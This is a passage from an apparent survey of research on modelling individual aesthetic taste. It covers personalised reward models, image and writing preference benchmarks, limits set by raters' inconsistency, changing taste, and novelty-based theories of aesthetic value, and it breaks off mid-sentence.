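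For people in that 28%, the average opinion is the opposite of their own on the question that divides raters most. If the illustrator is one of them, a reward model that pools everyone's ratings will steer her assistant away from what she likes, and more ratings from other people will not correct it.

Low agreement does not always mean that people have opposite preferences. Shared preferences were weakest in the jokes dataset, but reversals improved the correlation there by only 0.004 to 0.007. Reversals improved it by 0.020 in one photograph dataset and 0.003 in the other, and Higashi could not determine why the two differed.

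The 28% also describes only one group of raters. In another dataset, 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks. Reversals improved the correlation by 0.007 in this group, compared with 0.021 in LAPIS. The difference remained when LAPIS was cut down to the same number of raters and ratings. These raters also rated fashion and landscapes, and those who went against the group on art were no more likely to do so on the other two. The illustrator's assistant therefore shouldn't assume that someone with contrary taste in one kind of work will have it in another. Higashi developed the hypotheses after analysing the first dataset, so they still need a test planned in advance.

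### How far twenty ratings go

In LAPIS, the reweighting version improved on predictions from average taste by 0.092 with 20 ratings from a person and by 0.123 with 100, so the first 20 ratings gave about three-quarters of that improvement. The improvement was just as large for artworks that were new to both the person and the model.

A small number of ratings is enough because the model has already learned from other people how tastes commonly differ. For example, it has already learned that abstraction matters to people, so it only needs the illustrator's ratings to work out where she stands on it. This helps her if her taste differs from other people's in a way that their tastes also differ from one another. If the other raters had all agreed about cast shadows, nothing in training would have led the model to use any of its eight numbers for shadows.

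The artworks were also new only in a limited sense. Higashi set aside a fifth of the collection at a time for testing, so the training data would usually have included other cubist paintings when a cubist painting was tested. The result is much better evidence about the illustrator's next crime cover than about the poetry cover.

The study also did not test how much of people's taste in art comes from attachments to particular works. Higashi fitted the item-by-item version of the model only to datasets of faces, where it did not improve predictions for unseen faces. Even if such attachments matter for art, the model could not use them for a new painting, because each adjustment applies only to an item in the training data.

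A questionnaire about the illustrator would be a poor substitute for the ratings. In LAPIS, the four numbers for each person predicted their preference for abstract art very well, but contained almost no information about their age, sex or stated interest in art.

### What an interview adds

Talking to a person about pictures might be a more useful way to predict her judgement of them. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, tested this with 30 people in their twenties. Each person rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, then answered 35 questions from a language model in a text chat. The model adapted its questions to their answers and asked, for example, which everyday scenes they found beautiful and whether an image had ever given them goosebumps.

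The system combined an image model's prediction with scores for how well written descriptions fitted each photograph. The image model was a neural network trained first on many people's average ratings and then on the individual's own. One language model suggested descriptions that might explain the errors of an early version of the system, based on the analysis of the interview and the photographs that version had predicted worst. A second language model produced the scores. For each person, the system learned from 255 photographs and predicted ratings of the other 45.

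Its average error was 0.549 points, compared with 0.561 for the image model alone, an improvement of 2.3%. Predictions improved for 70% of participants. The improvement was larger for the photographs people liked most, averaging 21% on the 59 ratings of 5 in the test. A creative assistant mainly needs to find images that someone will love, so this may be the more useful result, although 59 ratings is a small sample.

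The interview seems to have contributed very little. Removing it changed the system's error by just 0.003 points, to 0.552. Abe and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the interview was crucial, because only the version that used it was significantly better than the image model. When the researchers used descriptions without the image model, the lowest error was 0.607 with the interview and 0.598 without it, both clearly worse than the 0.561 that the image model achieved alone. The comparison is not quite even, since the image model had the advantage of learning from the average ratings first. Still, descriptions were a poor replacement for what the model learned directly from ratings, though they helped when added to it.

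Human predictors did worse than all of the AI systems. For each participant, five of the others studied the 255 ratings and a summary of the interview, then predicted the remaining 45. Their errors tended towards their own ratings. The system beat the best of the five for 22 of the 30 participants, and so did the image model alone. These predictors were strangers to the participant, so the result is weak evidence of how well an art director who has worked with an illustrator for ten years would do.

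### The ceiling set by people's own inconsistency

More than two weeks later, the participants rated the 45 test photographs again. On average, their new ratings were further from their original ones than the system's predictions were. Abe and colleagues show the size of this difference only on a chart, but it must have been more than about half a point, because it exceeded the errors of both the full system and the image model. They suggest that an AI system may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than the person's future self can.

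The result is less remarkable than that makes it sound, because comparing two ratings counts the person's inconsistency twice. Suppose that every rating is a stable level of liking plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A predictor that knew the stable liking exactly would still miss each rating by an average of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

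Two ratings of the same photograph both contain errors, so they differ by an average of

$$2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

The perfect predictor's error is therefore about 71% of the re-rating difference. If people's ratings changed by 0.60 points on average, a plausible figure, the lowest error any system could achieve would be about 0.42. A system with an error of 0.549 would then be more accurate than people's own re-ratings, but could still improve substantially.

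The comparison also favoured the system because its training ratings and the ratings it had to predict came from the same stage of the study, whereas the re-ratings came at least two weeks later. If someone was feeling generous when they first rated the photographs, the system could learn that from the training ratings.

Some of the change over those two weeks may have been a real change in taste. Two ratings can't separate real change from random error, although models in which liking changes with exposure are meant to predict part of the real change. If some of the change was real, both the random error and the lowest possible prediction error are smaller than estimates based on the re-rating difference.

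One of the datasets that Higashi analysed allows a rough estimate of how well any model could predict a person's ratings of art. The 129 people who rated the LAPIS works in the second sample saw some images twice, and their two ratings had a correlation of about 0.6. If the errors are independent, no model can expect a correlation above $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77, with a single rating. The average opinion of each artwork reached about 0.48, and the best personalised version, which had learned from the LAPIS raters, reached 0.516. Personalisation therefore covered only about an eighth of the distance between average opinion and the estimated maximum. It would probably cover more among the LAPIS raters, whose tastes differed more, but there is no matching re-rating figure for them.

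Inconsistency limits the prediction of a single rating much more than it limits learning someone's general taste, because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of ratings. In one of the face datasets, seven people rated all 5,500 faces twice. A person's departure from the average on a given face hardly repeated, with a correlation of 0.12 between the two rounds. But when Higashi split the LAPIS artworks into two halves and measured each person's preference for abstract art in both, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.96.

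People can also compare items faster than they can rate them. In a test with five people, Bethi and colleagues found that comparisons took 10.7 seconds per item and ratings took 27.3 seconds. However, one comparison usually carries less information than one rating.

The developers of the illustrator's assistant could estimate how accurately any model could predict her choices by showing her 20 of her old pairs again. Suppose she makes the same choice on 17 of them, or 85%. If she is equally likely to go against her usual preference on every pair, she does so about 8% of the time, and a perfect model would agree with her about 92% of the time. An assistant that predicts 80% of her choices would then be about 12 percentage points below its limit, rather than 20. The 92% estimate applies only to pairs like the ones she repeated.

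### What stated criteria leave out

Spangher and colleagues measured the limits of verbal description on a far larger scale than the interview study. Their data cover 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The tasks use judgements people made for purposes other than the study, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, whether an editor picked a story and how many upvotes a joke received.

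For each task, the researchers compared three models. The first uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. The second adds criteria stated in words, such as whether a story has "no stumbles read aloud", and a language model scores each text against them. The third, the full model, is a language model that learns directly from the texts and the decisions, with the criteria scores as extra input. The articulability gap is the difference in accuracy between the full model and the second model.

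Accuracy here means the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that stated criteria can capture is

$$\frac{A_{\text{stated}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

On upvotes for short stories, the stated criteria reached 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the stated criteria achieved 57% of the full model's gain (0.165 of 0.292), which leaves a gap of 43%.

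A gap like this could mean that the researchers had not thought of enough criteria, so they used several automated methods to look for more. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that an endless search would reach only 0.668. The pool of criteria also drew on online rubrics and professional guidance that people had written for other purposes. No expert wrote criteria for the study, though, so a good fiction editor might still have found something that the search missed.

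The full model could also be using signals unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. Correcting for such signals lowered its accuracy on the same task from 0.79 towards an estimated limit of 0.73. If 0.73 is the limit, stated criteria, with an accuracy of 0.668, would capture about 73% of predictable preference. A gap would remain, but its size depends heavily on which signals the researchers count as irrelevant.

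Fiction and academic peer review had the largest gaps, at 34% to 39% of predictable preference. The gap reached 26% on some mathematics tasks and 28% on some coding tasks. The researchers were surprised that stated criteria captured about 85% of what was predictable about upvotes for jokes. The gap also depended on the type of judge. For fiction, there was no gap on best-of lists compiled by editors, but a 43% gap on readers' upvotes. Across tasks, the gap tended to be wider when more people took part in each decision.

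Novelty and surprise seem to account for some of the gap. Two people read 50 texts per task that the full model had rated much higher than the stated criteria did, and described how they differed from texts with a small gap. Their percentages imply that about 32% of the texts stood out for clear writing, 27% for a twist or surprise and 17% for novelty. The readers could usually name these qualities but struggled to define them further.

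Novelty might be hard to score simply because a judge has to know what already exists to recognise a new idea. The full model had trained on thousands of other texts from the same field, whereas the language model that applied the criteria scored each text separately. So some of the gap may come from missing background knowledge, which developers could supply, rather than from a standard that nobody can put into words. An assistant might better judge whether the paper cover looks fresh if it could compare it with the poetry covers already in the shops.

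The gap affects which texts a model selects. In one test, Spangher and colleagues took groups of competing texts, such as several answers to the same question, and checked how often the text each model selected was one that people had chosen. The full model did better on 13 of 16 tasks. Its advantage was 17 percentage points for predicting which papers other researchers cite and 6 points for predicting story upvotes.

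They also tried this on new stories, most of them written by AI, and had each model rank the other's favourites. The full model's favourites ranked at about the 70th percentile by the stated criteria, while the favourites chosen by stated criteria ranked at only about the 60th percentile by the full model. For a prompt about a necromancer, the stated criteria favoured a tense scene with plenty of dialogue between a master and an apprentice, while the full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue and a stronger voice. Choosing by stated criteria therefore seems to miss some of what a person prefers, while choosing with the full model loses less of what the criteria capture. Nobody asked readers which of these new stories they preferred, so this is weaker evidence than the test on texts that people had already judged.

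All of these figures describe shared preference and leave individual taste in the error term. A gap of 39% therefore does not mean that 39% of the illustrator's taste cannot be put into words, and the full model would not recover the preferences that are peculiar to her. If 72% of readers like an ambiguous ending and 28% dislike it equally strongly, their upvotes will show a moderate liking for ambiguity, and a model trained on them will be wrong about the 28%. The wider gaps for larger groups of judges might suggest that one person's standards are easier to state than a crowd's. Testing that would require many judgements from each person and a serious attempt to state that person's criteria.

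### Finished works by other people

In nearly all of this research, people judged finished things that somebody else had made. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test for these models, which supplies 10 or 100 of a person's ratings of existing images. Many benchmarks of reward models are similar but use AI outputs instead of photographs. These tests suit a viewer, who can only give a disappointing photograph a low rating. The illustrator can change a disappointing draft, and she needs an assistant to give her some idea of which change she would like.

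In *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, Krol and McCormack tested how well AI models could reproduce an artist's ranking of abstract line drawings. The artist had built the program that made the drawings and had sold work made with it, so the person judging the designs was also their maker. The artist made 1,500 comparisons to rank 100 designs, some random and some chosen by hand. But the designs were all finished images from a single program with 17 adjustable settings, and the researchers treated the ranking as a fixed right answer. They did not test whether a model could predict what the artist would think of a drawing that those settings could not produce.

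## Personalised reward models for writing, images and music

A personalised reward model takes in some description of the person as well as the work, so it can give the same book cover a high score for the illustrator and a low score for her editor. The illustrator's 200 choices are too few to train a whole neural network, so developers usually train most of the model on many people's choices and fit only a small part to hers. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the better personalised models usually beat models of general taste by a few percentage points.

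### A vector inferred from a few choices

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents each person as a latent vector, a short list of numbers inferred from their choices. A neural network called an encoder takes a few of the illustrator's choices and returns an average and a spread for each number in her vector. A second network, the reward model, takes the brief, the image and a vector drawn from that range, and returns a score. Neither network needs further training for a new user, because the encoder can estimate her vector from her choices.

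Developers train the two networks together. For each person in the training data, they minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log P(\text{choices} \mid z)\right] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right)$$

where $z$ is the vector, $q$ is the encoder's range of likely vectors for this person, and $p$ is a standard bell curve that serves as the starting assumption about everyone. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty for giving a low probability to choices the person made. The second term measures how far the encoder has moved from the starting assumption, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Several choices that all favour muted covers will justify a move. If the choices point in different directions, the range stays wide.

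An assistant could use that range to decide when to ask the illustrator another question. But like the four numbers in Higashi's model, the vector can only represent differences that the training population has already shown.

The method did poorly in a later comparison. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two collections of chatbot conversations in which users had chosen between answers. It predicted about 58% of the choices in each, while a Bradley–Terry model with no information about individuals predicted 67% and 63%. The Bradley–Terry model was trained on the unfiltered data, which may have helped it, but a personalised design clearly doesn't guarantee better predictions.

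### A personal mix of shared components

Low-rank reward modelling starts with a few scoring functions that everyone shares and gives each person their own mix of them. For person $u$, brief $x$ and image $y$, the score is

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, r_k(x, y)$$

where $r_k$ is a shared component and $w_{u,k}$ is how much it counts for this person. Bose and colleagues proposed a version for language models in 2025, under the name LoRe. The sum works like the one that predicted Joe's rating of *Titanic*, with one important difference. Each component is a neural network that reads the image itself, so a cover that nobody has rated gets a score immediately.

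Suppose there are two components, one that responds to how quiet a cover is and one to how striking it is. In practice, nobody names the components. The illustrator's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and her editor's are 0.2 and 0.8.

| | Quiet component | Striking component | Illustrator's score | Editor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Cover B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

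The gap is 0.9 in both cases, so the model gives a 71% chance that the illustrator will pick A and the same chance that the editor will pick B. With equal weights, both covers would score 1.25 and the model would give each a 50% chance.

The model learns her weights from her choices. If the weights must add up to 1 and she picked the quieter cover in 7 of 10 pairs like this one, the best-fitting weights are about 0.78 and 0.22. The components stay fixed while the model learns the weights, so it has only one number to estimate. Ten choices are enough for a rough estimate, but they would be almost useless for training a full neural network.

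This economy limits which preferences the model can learn. Suppose both components learned from designers who had judged only flat covers, and both ignore cast shadows. Each component then gives the paper cover and a flat version of it the same score, and so does every possible mix of the two components. Even if the illustrator chose the paper version fifty times, the scores would stay equal, because her choices can alter only the weights. To capture her preference, the developers would have to retrain the components or add a new one.

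Some versions also restrict the weights. PAL, for example, models a person's preferences as a weighted average of a few prototypes, with no negative weights. If one prototype for music rewards loud, polished recordings and another rewards soft, polished ones, no average of the two will favour the tape hiss and slightly detuned piano that a composer might want. Higashi found that 28% of raters took the opposite side from the population on abstract art, which suggests that this restriction could matter unless the prototypes already represent both sides.

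### A written profile and a judge that applies it

A language model can describe a person in words instead. The system that Zhang and colleagues built, P-GenRM, takes four steps:

1. It reads some of the person's past choices and anything they have said about what they like.
2. It writes a short persona suited to the current request.
3. It turns the persona into scoring criteria and gives each one a weight.
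4. It scores each candidate against the criteria.

For the illustrator, the criteria might be that the title is readable at thumbnail size, the design is restrained and the cover makes someone browsing look twice. She could read and correct this list, which she can't do with a vector. Written criteria can also apply to a new medium. However, the language model might just as easily write "uses heavy type and flat colour", which fits her crime covers equally well but would be little help with the poems.

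P-GenRM correctly predicted 72.7% of choices in one collection of conversations and 65.3% in the other, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for the model without personal information. Accuracy rose to 75.9% and 68.1% when the researchers had P-GenRM write 16 profiles of each person, added judgements based on the profiles of eight similar users, and averaged the results. Similar users' profiles were a poor replacement for the person's own, and using them alone lowered accuracy to 66.9% and 57.7%, below the model without personal information.

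Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, learned criteria from people's own Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. A language model reads several of a person's texts and proposes criteria, each about a single feature. The system then discards any criterion that too few of those same texts satisfy. At a strict setting, it keeps only criteria that all of them satisfy. A new text's score is the share of the remaining criteria that it meets. Training rewards the language model for proposing criteria that the person's own writing satisfies and AI imitations of it do not.

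A text passed if it met every criterion on its supposed author's list. In one version of the system, the criteria were trained to catch imitations, yet 77% of the best imitator's Reddit posts passed, compared with 85% of people's real posts. The gap was narrower for Amazon reviews (91% against 93%) and headlines (81% against 83%).

This method would be a bad guide to the poetry cover. Nearly all of the illustrator's past work uses flat colour, so the filter could easily keep it as a criterion, and the paper cover would then lose marks for its shadows. If she had started using rough textures six months ago, the filter would discard texture as a criterion because her older covers lack it. Qiu and colleagues want stable criteria, which makes sense for recognising someone's usual style. But the criteria describe what the person tends to do, and an artist may do something out of habit without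 valuing it.

### Judging writing without obvious faults

A reward model can appear to have good taste because it detects mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out. They had 20 language models respond to creative prompts, from poems to advertising copy, and removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept pairs of responses if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too different. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

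Four sequence classifiers, the standard kind of reward model that assigns a text a number, averaged 52.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some classifiers score about 95% on benchmarks of safety and correctness, which suggests that much of their apparent judgement on ordinary tests probably comes from detecting faults.

The paper contrasts this result with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before they decide. That figure comes from one model on the English pairs, which scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. The three reasoning reward models averaged about 65% across both languages. General-purpose language models averaged 53.9%, and the ones designed to reason did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 48.1% in English. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Writing out reasons evidently isn't enough by itself, and the best model's success may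 owe more to its training.

In the benchmark, the lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so an unusual length could still help a classifier pick the preferred text. Two classifiers also have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The paper emphasises that one classifier got only 18.2% of Chinese poetry pairs right, but the percentages in that column suggest that there were only about 11 pairs, so the classifier would have got two right.

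For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum and treated the one with more upvotes as better. Older stories have had longer to gather votes, so they used only pairs in which the newer story won. They also balanced the lengths, since longer stories had won about 65% of the time. Their best reward models, trained on 43,827 such pairs, matched readers' preferences on 78% of 2,480 test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model without special training.

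These precautions mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about dates levelled off at 65%, although it had about nine times as many examples. Another model, trained on about a million pairs that followed the rule but were not balanced for length, levelled off at 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

In this study, a model trained to give reasons before its verdict did worse (72%) than one that gave its verdict directly (about 78%). The reasons it was trained on came from GPT-4.1, which may have been wrong about why readers liked a story. The labels may also explain part of the conflict with WritingPreferenceBench. The annotators there applied a written scale, so a judge that reasons from criteria used a similar method to theirs. Reddit readers vote for what they enjoy, and Spangher and colleagues found that a directly trained model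 can predict such votes much better than stated criteria can.

The 78% also fell when Fein and colleagues applied their reward model to new AI-written stories. For each of 40 prompts, they used the model to pick the best and worst of a set of stories. Crowd workers preferred the story it ranked highest 57% of the time and the one it ranked lowest 41% of the time. The trained model did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did no better than chance, but it had lost most of its advantage over guessing.

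Both benchmarks measure shared taste. A model with a perfect score on either would predict what trained annotators or Reddit readers tend to prefer, which is useful for filtering out dull writing, but a novelist with unusual taste might still disagree with it all the time.

### Predicting personal preferences without seeing the person

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out to test individual preference directly in *Personalized RewardBench*. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle or society, each from a different user. Each comes with a list of things the user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the list and another to avoid it, and a reward model had to identify the one meant to satisfy it.

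Gemini-3-Flash itself got the best score, 75.94% on the lifestyle questions, and scored 72.36% on arts and entertainment. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation, but by default the models received only a question and two answers, without the user's profile or list. A score of 76% in those conditions is weak evidence of how well a model can use personal information. It shows that someone who hadn't seen the user's profile could have guessed many of these "personal" preferences, because the lists overlap with what most readers would want.

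Human ratings of the answers support this reading. In the arts questions, the preferred answers averaged 4.84 out of 5 for meeting the user's list and the rejected ones 1.46, as the design intended. But the preferred answers also scored higher on helpfulness, at 4.89 against 4.39, so a model could use ordinary quality to identify them. Gemini-3-Flash may have had a further advantage because it was judging answers it had written.

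Adding the user's history lowered accuracy. General reward models have never learned to use someone's ten earlier questions to infer what they want in answer to the next one. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of the user's likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original score. A judge given the user's true criteria was almost always right, so inferring the criteria from the history is harder than applying them. The illustrator's assistant would have the same trouble, and her criteria for the poetry cover may not be in her history.

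Each user contributed only one question, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model predicts someone better as it sees more of their choices. Ma and colleagues had to adapt several personalised models that normally learn from many choices per person. The adapted version of variational preference learning scored 58% on the arts questions, compared with 59% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The benchmark is also meant to identify reward models that will guide a generator well. Across six reward models, rank on the benchmark correlated with the rank of the resulting answers at 0.26 when the reward models were used to select from 16 candidates, and at 0.37 when they were used to train the generator. Both correlations are low, though higher than those for two older benchmarks, and six models are too few to measure a correlation reliably.

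### Personal taste in images

Images offer better evidence because some datasets contain many ratings from each person. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated pictures, with fifteen people rating each picture. Their model, PAMELA, learns a vector for every person in the training data and uses details such as age and nationality.

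A new person rates 15 images. PAMELA turns each image into a list of numbers and averages the lists, giving more weight to images with higher ratings. It then finds the five people in the training data with the most similar averages and blends their vectors. PAMELA would represent the illustrator using this blend of other people's vectors and her demographic details.

For 27 new people, PAMELA predicted which of two images a person had rated higher with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a strong model of general taste. Both figures include many pairs that the person rated almost equally. Without the closest pairs, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

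A better test of personalisation uses pairs of images on which people disagree. If one person prefers A and another prefers B, a model with a single score per image must be wrong about one of them, so it gets 50% overall. PAMELA got 61.4% for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people. The 15 ratings therefore help only slightly with the choices that personalisation is meant to predict.

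Maerten and colleagues used PAMELA to improve pictures. In each of up to five rounds, a language model proposed new wordings of a prompt, an image generator produced a picture from each, and PAMELA selected the one that a particular person should like most. Six people from the training data then compared the results 7,650 times without knowing where each picture came from. On a scale like the one used to rate chess players, pictures tailored to the viewer scored 1,065, pictures tailored to someone else 1,038 and the originals 1,016. These scores imply that people preferred a picture tailored to them over one tailored to another person about 54% of the time, and over the original about 57% of the time. Pictures revised using HPSv3 scored 959, below the originals.

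This is good evidence that personal taste can guide generation, since the people who supplied the ratings also judged the results. It also suggests that much of the improvement did not come from personalisation, because people still preferred pictures tailored to someone else over the originals.

*PALATE* makes it possible to measure the personal share more directly. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PALATE*, studied portrait retouching, where the question is which of three professional edits of a photograph someone prefers. Their score has three parts:

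$$R_u(x, y) = G(x, y) + C_{c(u)}(x, y) + e_u^{\top} h(x, y)$$

$G$ is the taste everyone shares, $C$ adjusts it for $u$'s group of people with similar taste, and the last term adjusts it for $u$ alone by multiplying a personal vector $e_u$ by a description $h$ of the edit. Twenty-five volunteers, divided among five aesthetic styles, ranked the edits of 1,000 portraits. The researchers tested the model on six volunteers and 200 portraits that were not in its training data.

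| What the model used | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| PickScore, a general model of image preferences | 58.1% |
| Shared taste only | 71.8% |
| Shared taste and the wrong group | 69.9% |
| Shared taste and the right group | 72.8% |
| The same, with 50 rankings from the new person | 72.9% |

PALATE beat PickScore by almost 15 points, but nearly 14 of those came from learning what people in general like in a retouched portrait. Matching the individual to the right group added one point, and 50 rankings from the individual added about a tenth of a point. A simpler way of fitting the personal vector to those 50 rankings lowered accuracy, to 71.9%. Tastes may differ less in retouching than in art, and 25 volunteers are a small sample. Still, the result is a reason for caution about comparisons like the one between PAMELA and HPSv3. When a personalised model has trained on the kind of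 image in the test and its rival hasn't, some of its lead may come from that training rather than from learning the individual's taste.

A system can also generate a new picture directly from a person's history. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives pictures a person liked and disliked to a language model that can read images. Information from the model's middle layers was best for telling people apart, and could pick the right person out of 300 about 6% of the time, roughly 19 times as often as guessing. Information from its top layers was best for separating liked images from disliked ones. PrefGen feeds both kinds of information to an image generator, together with a description of one image the person liked.

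Fifteen people with experience in visual design compared PrefGen's pictures with those of rival systems, and preferred PrefGen's more than 63% of the time in every comparison. They judged whether a picture matched the examples in somebody else's history, which is a fair test of whether PrefGen can continue a visible style. The study didn't ask the people whose histories they saw, who might have found the same pictures repetitive.

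### Following a change of taste

Most of these systems assume that a person's taste stays the same. P-GenRM can adapt to the situation, for example when someone wants short answers while driving and longer ones at home. But it selects past choices at random, so it may weight a choice from two years ago the same as one from yesterday. Most of PrefGen's training data came from about 50,000 simulated users, each with a list of around fifty liked and disliked visual attributes. If those lists stay fixed, the data contain no examples of a taste developing. The "taste evolution" in PALATE's full title refers to rounds of training, which don't require anyone's taste to change. In these rounds, the system passes what it has learned about individuals up to the groups and the shared model, then back down.

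Models usually handle changing taste by giving recent choices more weight or ignoring old ones. Suppose the illustrator has always chosen flat covers over textured ones, then switches to textured for good. A simple model predicts whichever she chose more often in her last ten comparisons. It gets her first five textured choices wrong, has a tie on the sixth and is right from the seventh onwards. A model that uses only her last three choices makes two mistakes after the switch, but two unusual clicks among those three are enough to make its next prediction wrong.

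The ten-choice model correctly predicts at least 94 of the 100 choices that follow the switch. A benchmark that averages over all 100 would make it look excellent, although it missed the change completely. The first few choices matter most for a creative assistant, because she is deciding then what her new work will be like, and she may have finished the cover by the time the model adapts.

To predict the switch, a model would need evidence from before it happened, such as the number of flat covers she had recently made. Giving more weight to her most recent choices can't help, because those were all for flat covers.

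### A test on a maker's own new work

Hardly any of the people in these studies were judging their own work. Qiu and colleagues came closest, because their data were texts by the people whose preferences they were modelling. But posted texts are an uncertain guide to a writer's standards, because the writer may have been unhappy with them and the data don't include discarded drafts. Krol and McCormack did have an artist rank designs from the artist's own program, but all the designs came from the same 17 settings.

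A test of generative taste would have to measure how well a model predicts a maker's verdict on work that differs from their recorded past work. An illustrator could save every draft for a year, including abandoned ones, and note whether she wants to keep, change or drop each one. The model would predict each verdict before she gave it, and she would not see the prediction, in case it influenced her. A composer could do the same with several versions of a passage.

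Other people would have to decide which drafts count as departures before anyone knew the verdicts. They might look for a material, technique or structure that does not appear in the earlier work. Accuracy on these drafts should be reported separately, because a year's work will mostly be small variations, and a good score on those could hide a failure on the departures.

The researchers would also need to compare the model with other ways of predicting her judgements. PALATE's results show why one of these should be a model of shared taste trained on the same kind of material. Another could simply assume that she will judge a new draft as she judged the most similar old one. A colleague who knows her work well would be harder to beat than the strangers in Abe and colleagues' study. She should also judge some drafts twice, so that the researchers know how consistent her verdicts are.

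One person would probably not produce enough unusual work to test the model. If she made 12 drafts that counted as departures and the model was right about 9 of them, there would be a 7% chance of doing at least that well by guessing. Forty makers with ten such drafts each would provide 400 verdicts, enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from guessing as long as the results did not depend on a few individuals.

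This would still only test whether a model can judge departures after the maker has thought of them. A harder version would have the assistant propose some of the drafts. The illustrator would receive these unlabelled, mixed with proposals from a generator that had no access to her record, and say which she wanted to develop. If she chose the assistant's unfamiliar proposals more often than the generator's, that would be evidence that her record had helped the assistant find something new that she wanted.

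## Taste that depends on what a person has already seen and made

A fixed score per image can't represent the illustrator's boredom after making forty flat covers. Several theories of aesthetic value include a person's history in the calculation. They explain fairly well why she would tire of flat colour, but they reveal much less about what she would like instead.

### How an average misses boredom

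Suppose a person values a familiar style at 0.9, minus 0.1 for each time she has already seen it, and a new style at 0.4. Her first five responses to the familiar style are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A model that averages them gives the style a fixed score of 0.7. By the seventh showing, she values the style at only 0.3, less than the new one, but the model still scores it 0.7 and offers it again.

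Updating the average after every response doesn't help much. Her first ten responses average 0.45, so the model offers the familiar style an eleventh time, though by then it is worth −0.1 to her. Every response was accurate, but the model wrongly treats them as ten measurements of one fixed quantity.

### Novelty as part of value

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people most like things with moderate "arousal potential", his term for everything about an object that tends to raise arousal, including its novelty and complexity. *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* (beim Graben, 2024) quotes a 1970 passage in which Berlyne described pleasure as rising with arousal potential to a peak, then falling and finally becoming negative. On a graph, this makes an inverted U. Repetition makes a thing less novel, which lowers its arousal potential. A cover that an illustrator finds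 too strange at first therefore becomes more likeable with repeated viewing, while one that started at the peak becomes dull. But the curve alone doesn't locate the peak for a particular person, or show how to combine novelty and complexity into one number.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, based interest on learning instead. He assumes that people store their experience by compressing it, which means finding regularities that allow a shorter description. The fewer bits someone needs to encode an image, the more beautiful it is to them. Interest is the rate at which that beauty grows:

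$$I(D, O(t)) \sim \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t}$$

where $D$ is the image, $O(t)$ is the state of the observer at time $t$, $B$ is beauty and $I$ is interest. Suppose a cut-paper pattern takes the illustrator 1,000 bits to encode at first, 700 after a second look and 690 after a third. The second look saved 300 bits and the third saved only 10, so the pattern is now more beautiful to her than it was at first but no longer very interesting. Television static might take 1,000 bits every time and a blank page 5. Neither offers any saving, so both are boring.

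Surprise alone is a poor measure of interest. Schmidhuber's first artificial systems, in 1990, earned rewards in proportion to their prediction errors. Random static would keep such a system's errors high forever, so in 1991 he began rewarding improvement in its predictions instead.

On this account, the ideal balance of order and complexity that Birkhoff's formula tried to measure does not exist, because the same work can be interesting to one person and noise to another. Schmidhuber's example is Schoenberg's twelve-tone music, which people tend to appreciate more once they have studied its rules. He applies the principle to makers as well as audiences, and describes how rewarding it was to find the simple geometry behind one of his own drawings after hundreds of failed attempts. However, he deliberately leaves out praise, money and the memories people attach to a song, which could all affect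 what an illustrator wants to make, and nobody can observe how many bits an image takes up in her head.

The cognitive scientists Aenne Brielmann and Peter Dayan (2021), in *A computational model of aesthetic value*, tried to account for findings that seem to conflict. People like things that are easy to process and things they have met before. They also get bored and enjoy learning, yet they choose some experiences over and over. The model adds two terms:

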